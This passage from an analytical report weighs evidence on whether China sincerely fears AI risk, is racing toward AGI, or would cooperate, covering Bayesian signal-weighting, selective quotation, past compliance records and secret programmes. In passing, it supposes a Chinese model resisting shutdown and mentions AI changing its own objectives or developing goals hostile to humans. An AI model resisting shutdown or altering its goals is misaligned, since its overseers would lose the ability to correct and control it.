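Together, these interventions keep technology, talent and demand for chips inside China. They are consistent with the export controls that Beijing proposed in October, and they would help China in a long rivalry with the United States. But some of them slow the companies down, and officials have not pooled the country's best chips or told competing laboratories to merge their work, which would be the obvious way to reach AGI sooner.

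### Several races or one?

Brookings argues that China is making "a fundamentally different bet" from America's, with Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration (AI in cars, phones and robots).

Efficiency is the least convincing of these as a separate race. One technique, mixture of experts, reduces computing by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. Another, quantisation, stores the model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs without worsening its performance, according to Brookings. These methods let a company with fewer chips build a better model, so they are as useful to a company pursuing AGI as to one that is not. Brookings also says that Chinese companies are "also rushing to build world-class foundation models". Their orders for Nvidia hardware suggest that they would use much more computing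 power if they could get it.

The other two are better evidence of different priorities, because the state promotes them directly through programmes such as AI Plus. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad. China's lead in robotics, however, is mainly in manufacturing. Graylin reports that Unitree, a leading robot maker, built between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 but has done little work on software and training. Chinese robot makers need better models to make their machines useful, and training those models takes the same scarce chips that language-model companies want.

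Brookings' description therefore fits the government better than it fits the leading laboratories. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are trying to catch up with the American frontier using whatever chips they can find. The government supports them, but it also wants robots, factories and a domestic chip industry, and in 2026 it was willing to make the laboratories wait for chips to help build that industry.

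## How far can these indicators be trusted?

Beijing decides what to publish about its intentions, and analysts abroad decide what to translate and quote. Both choices can introduce errors, some of which make China look more cautious than it is and others more aggressive.

### How much should one speech change a mind?

A Chinese leader gives up very little by making a speech about AI's dangers, and he may have diplomatic reasons to make one even if he isn't worried. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how little such a speech should count. The numbers below are invented.

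Suppose an observer starts at even odds that Chinese leaders are sincerely concerned about AI. She thinks they would give a speech about its dangers with probability 0.9 if they were sincere and 0.7 if they were not. After hearing one, she should put the chance of sincerity at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent. Now suppose that instead of a speech she sees the government give up an advantage, such as by holding back a leading Chinese model because it resisted shutdown. If she thinks this would happen with probability 0.4 if leaders were sincere and 0.05 if they were not, she should put the chance of sincerity at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent.

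| What she observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| One costly act | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Five speeches, treated as independent | 0.59 | 0.17 | 78% |
| Five speeches that all repeat one party line | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |

A step that requires sacrifice is much better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because an insincere government would almost never take it. Even a sincere government would probably not take it, but the absence of such a step is still some evidence against sincerity. If an observer who thought sincerity 50 per cent likely has waited long enough to expect such a step and seen none, she should lower her estimate to 39 per cent.

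The 78 per cent would be right only if each speaker decided independently what to say. Chinese officials mostly don't, because they are expected to repeat phrases the party has approved, such as "always under human control", so five speeches may contain little more information than one.

Speakers can also learn what their audience listens for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies, and warns that incentives can change a signal's meaning over time. If foreign analysts search every speech by Xi for "loss of control", his speechwriters have a reason to include it.

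Technical understanding is harder to fake than concern. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that he is treating a risk "very seriously". But in a long conversation, they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan thinks this evidence helps predict what China might do, but doesn't guarantee that China will act. He would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls.

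### Does China urge restraint because it is behind?

Appeals for caution from a country that trails in a race deserve some suspicion, because that country gains if the leader stops. But the Chinese government has not asked for a general pause, and it rejected the slowdown that American executives proposed in September 2026. A government that cared only about catching up could have welcomed an American slowdown and refused the chip controls that came with the proposal.

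The suspicion applies more to complaints about "reckless competition" and "exclusive groups" than to warnings about loss of control. Such warnings help Chinese companies less and can give regulators a reason to restrict those companies.

If leaders warned about AI mainly because China was behind, their warnings should have faded as the gap narrowed. Instead, the warnings came from more senior people between 2023 and 2026. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, since AI also became more dangerous in those years.

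### Experts who do not decide

On 2 December 2026 several Chinese advisers discussed the American slowdown proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) attributed the words "Development is paramount" to "Chinese experts" in its headline. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) attributes them to one man, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI.

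Gao, Gong Ke and Xue Lan, none of whom can give orders to Chinese companies, differed more in the rest of the discussion. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, abilities close to those Western researchers fear most. Gong, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Xue, who chaired the panel, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

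A writer can also easily choose an expert opinion that suits their argument. Accurate quotations from Gao alone could support the claim that China is frightened of advanced AI, unconcerned about it or racing to develop it. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that, without sufficient countermeasures, self-improving AGI would end in catastrophe. In 2024, according to Sheehan, he described AGI as a distant possibility. In 2025 he called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between great powers.

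### Translation and a small circle of interpreters

In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version uses "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), which the AI model Claude translated and the newsletter Sinocism edited, uses "safety". Both translations are correct, so a count of the word "safety" depends on which version is searched.

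A translator's choice of words can also suggest a theory that the original may not contain. In November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* used the phrase 智能爆发, which jacquesthibs translates as "intelligence explosion". Western researchers use that term for AI that improves itself at a runaway pace, while some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article's main warning doesn't depend on the translation, because the article also says that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it doesn't call for slowing down.

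Readers who don't know Chinese depend on a few specialists, the most prominent of whom is Matt Sheehan. His papers are among the main English sources on Chinese AI policy. He also gave one of the dozen interviews behind Thompson's article, was one of two guests on a Center for Humane Technology podcast, and is the source for the claim that the *Qiushi* article is important. A reader who found his view in all four places might think that four analysts agreed. Sheehan is careful about uncertainty and has noted how Chinese views changed, but any mistake he made would spread widely.

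Specialists may also disagree more than they appear to. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in believing Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people think. Thompson reports that in a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder spoke of his devotion to building AGI, which supports Chorzempa's view in that company's case. Private remarks are valuable because they weren't addressed to the public, though a founder talking to investors also wants their money.

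News reports can also look like separate evidence when they share a source. Faisal's account of the Hong Kong forum relies on the South China Morning Post, so the two count as one source.

### How MIRI chose its "promising signals"

MIRI's memo of July 2026 lists 12 signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. The quotations are real and footnoted, and the title makes clear that MIRI was looking for encouraging evidence, but selecting evidence this way still affects what the list can prove.

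Of the twelve items MIRI lists, six are statements or promises by Chinese leaders and diplomats, and one is the Bletchley Declaration. The other five are about CnAISDA or individual scholars. Zeng Yi appears in four of those five, so a reader could easily overestimate how many prominent Chinese experts hold his views. No item concerns a law, a budget, a safety test or a decision about chips, and MIRI includes no evidence against its case.

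MIRI also left out stronger evidence for its own position. The April edition quoted The Economist on the Third Plenum, at which the party's leaders instructed officials to set up oversight of AI safety. In July MIRI dropped that item and added Xi's speech and a panel discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders. The instruction to officials was better evidence than the panel. MIRI doesn't mention TC260's framework either, which describes the dangers in more technical detail than any leader's speech.

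MIRI quotes Xi's speech in a way that changes its emphasis. One sentence quotes his call for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and then his request for monitoring and human control, so a reader would probably assume that the framework was meant to keep AI under control. Xi made these requests in separate points. He called for the framework in his fourth point, on global governance, and said its purpose was to make AI "better benefit humanity". He asked for monitoring and human control in his second point, and then complained about "overstretching the national security concept". MIRI's quotation stops just before that complaint, so readers don't learn that Xi attached a grievance to his warning.

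In a smaller error, MIRI says CnAISDA was founded in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment paper it cites came out that month but puts the launch in February.

Selecting quotations can remove most of their value as evidence, even when they are genuine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader gives 100 speeches. Each speech independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a warning about AI if he is sincere, and a 7 per cent chance if he isn't. The chance of at least five warnings is then 98 per cent if he is sincere and 84 per cent if he isn't. If a compiler reports only that she found at least five, an observer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the leader was sincere should raise that estimate to only 54 per cent. The observer would learn more from knowing how many of the 100 speeches contained a warning.

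Collections of alarming evidence have the same weakness. American hawks cite the 2017 national AI plan for its goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, but the plan also contains a passage that MIRI's first footnote cites as an early sign that China was willing to engage with other countries. The Jamestown Foundation's list of Chinese AGI programmes, which supports the case for a state-led race, doesn't compare those programmes with the much larger number devoted to factories, hospitals and city services.

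People who compile this evidence may have something to gain, whichever side they are on. MIRI wants a halt to superintelligence work, which is easier to defend if China might agree to one. Transformer describes an early sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI contest with the space race. A defence contractor can expect more business if Washington accepts that comparison. Such motives don't make the quoted facts false, but they are a reason to check what a compiler left out.

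### What the public record leaves out

Most of the evidence about China comes from civilian agencies and companies. The army and the intelligence services publish much less, although they may have the strongest reasons to want powerful AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examines nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the army and state defence companies awarded in 2020. It covers only public contracts, so it can show that the army was buying certain things, but not that it wasn't buying others.

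This gap affects the three claims unequally. Secret military work would be direct evidence on whether the state is racing, but weaker evidence on whether leaders fear AI, since frightened governments also build weapons.

Evidence about China today may also become outdated. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that apply equally to China. After a *power shift*, a state that behaved moderately while others could constrain it may behave differently once they can't. There may also be a *type shift*, in which a state's aims change because new leaders take charge or existing leaders want more as more becomes possible.

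Refusing American chips while behind is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead. Its attitude to safety could also change, in either direction. Singer and Sheehan found that the party tightens control when it feels strong, which suggests that catching up could bring stricter rules. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, Eric Xu of Huawei has said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should build faster. If he is right about what they can perceive, concern may grow as Chinese models improve. Huawei sells AI chips, however, so he has a commercial interest in telling laboratories to build faster.

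Success could instead make China's leaders more ambitious, because a country that thinks it is about to catch up has less to gain from stopping. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, describes China as having spent the year closing the gap while American employees were asking Washington to help set a slower pace.

### Ranking the evidence

CSET sorts costly signals by when the cost falls. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. It can incur sunk costs at the start, for example by building test facilities, or accept instalment costs later, such as continuing inspections. Reducible costs also fall at the start but can be recovered over time, as when investment in more interpretable models brings benefits.

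CSET counts registration requirements for algorithms among the sunk costs, but China's requirements mainly serve to control content, so they are not very diagnostic of concern about catastrophe. The ranking below therefore gives more weight to how diagnostic each kind of evidence is than to its cost. The ranking is a judgement, and others could reasonably place a row or two differently.

| Kind of evidence | Cost to the state | How diagnostic | What has been seen |
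|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a leading Chinese model over a dangerous ability | High | High, for concern | No known case |
| Letting foreigners inspect an unreleased model | High | High, for cooperation | No known case |
| Concentrating scarce chips in one AGI project | High | High, for a race | No known case |
| Keeping out American chips | High | Medium, against a race | H200 restrictions in 2026 |
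| Companies weakening or delaying their own models | Low; companies pay | Medium for companies, low for the state | Moonshot and Zhipu |
| Detailed technical standards and tests | Low to medium | Medium, for understanding | Version 3.0 of TC260's framework |
| Plans and instructions to officials | Low to medium | Medium, for priorities | AI Plus; the Third Plenum |
| Binding content rules | Medium | Low, for catastrophic risk | Registration of chatbots |
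| International declarations | Low | Low | Bletchley |
| Leaders' speeches | Very low | Low | Xi at WAIC |
| Experts' warnings | None | Very low, for the state's views | Andrew Yao; Zeng Yi |

The three most informative kinds of evidence are missing. The absence of the first two is evidence against Chinese concern about AI safety and interest in cooperation, and the absence of the third is evidence against a race to overtake the United States. None of these gaps is conclusive, because a government with the relevant intention might not have acted on it yet, or might have acted in secret.

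### Has China kept earlier promises?

A state's record helps show how far its promises predict its conduct. Four cases are useful because outsiders could collect some evidence of compliance.

| Promise | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1996: signed the treaty banning nuclear tests | Worldwide seismic monitoring | No confirmed test since; one disputed American accusation |
| 2010: the deadline for ending production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer | Air samples from South Korea and Japan | Illegal emissions, then a sharp fall |
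| September 2015: no theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain | Security companies; American indictments | Less hacking at first, then renewed accusations |
| September 2015: no intention to militarise the Spratly Islands | Satellite photographs | Weapons visible by 2016 |

The agreement on cyber-theft is the closest parallel to AI, because software is easy to hide and states can deny responsibility. Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed were based in China had fallen steeply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye gave several possible reasons, including Xi's reorganisation of the army and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers.

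In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose by breaking the agreement. This is consistent with a government that decides each time whether keeping its word is worthwhile, but the accusations come from the United States, a party to the dispute.

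Xi made his statement about the Spratlys, a disputed island group in the South China Sea, on the same day as the cyber agreement. He said only that China did "not intend" to militarise them, and Chinese officials later described the weapons there as defensive. The case is a reason to be cautious about loosely worded statements of intention. The reported pledge in Shenzhen to keep humans "involved" in military decisions is similarly loose, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

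China's record on nuclear testing is better. It has announced no test since July 1996, although neither it nor the United States has ratified the test-ban treaty. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, which the treaty's monitoring organisation could not confirm. China may have given up little by not testing, since the other main nuclear powers had also stopped.

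Another problem is that companies and local officials might ignore a promise from Beijing on AI, and violations might continue until somebody detected them. Something similar seems to have happened with CFC-11. Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of a rise in global emissions of the chemical. Factories were probably responsible, and there was no sign that Beijing had decided to break the rules. The government cracked down after the discovery, and a follow-up study in 2021 found that emissions had fallen back.

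Four cases are too few to estimate how often China keeps its promises, and a different four could make it look better or worse. But these cases suggest that China is more likely to keep a promise when the terms are precise, outsiders can measure the result, and breaking it has consequences for China. Its promises on AI so far meet few of these conditions.

### Could a secret AGI programme stay hidden?

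The absence of a visible crash programme is weak evidence that none exists if China could easily hide one. Whether it could depends on the programme's size, and chips would be the hardest part to hide. A secret state project could hardly rent foreign data centres, because their operators would know who the customer was, so it would need Chinese chips, stockpiled American ones or smuggled ones. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for a serious project if one organisation got most of them. But the chips more likely went to many separate buyers, and diverting them to a state project would leave companies short.

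Electricity use would reveal less. With servers and cooling, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need roughly 150 megawatts, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent of China's generating capacity and too little to notice in national statistics. Satellite photographs would show the site's substations and cooling equipment. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. But a data centre's purpose is harder to identify than a silo's, because the building looks the same whether it is training a secret model or running a shopping website.

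Even a programme with a large staff can stay secret for years. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments suspected the programme existed, but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

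Silence from researchers can be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If dozens of China's best AI researchers stopped publishing, changing jobs and attending conferences, their colleagues abroad would probably notice. But companies already keep some research confidential, which would make a gradual withdrawal harder to spot.

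A secret programme with computing clusters as large as the biggest American ones would be hard to hide from intelligence agencies for years, though they might not tell the public what they found. A project with a few hundred researchers and tens of thousands of chips could stay hidden much more easily. Its chances of reaching AGI first would depend on finding a method that needs far less computing power than American companies use.

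The state might not need a separate project, because it could let DeepSeek or another company do the research and take over the results when they became useful. Until officials intervened, there would be nothing secret to detect. More useful signs would be security officers in company laboratories, limits on what researchers publish, or a sudden transfer of chips to one company.

### The same tests for American statements

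American statements about AI are no easier to trust. In mid-September 2026 Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On 20 November he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. He lost nothing by making either remark, and a Chinese analyst could use them to argue opposite cases.

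The US government's talk of a decisive race also doesn't fit well with its actions. In Thompson's article, Sheehan paraphrases Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over". Yet the same administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and those approvals are better evidence of American priorities than the warning. A government that fully believed Bessent's warning would be unlikely to approve the sales, although some officials argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

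The companies' calls for a slowdown are a little more credible, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have sacrificed some of their own progress. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own work "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check either account, and fixing security problems also protects a company's property. A slowdown can also benefit a leading company by preserving its lead, and many people in China interpreted the September proposals that way.

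Neither executive speaks for the US government, but Chinese observers may assume they do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Americans make the same mistake when they treat a remark by DeepSeek's founder as Politburo policy.

China also has reasons to doubt American commitments. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. American policy can change with each election, so even a Chinese official who trusted one president would have to guess what the next would do.
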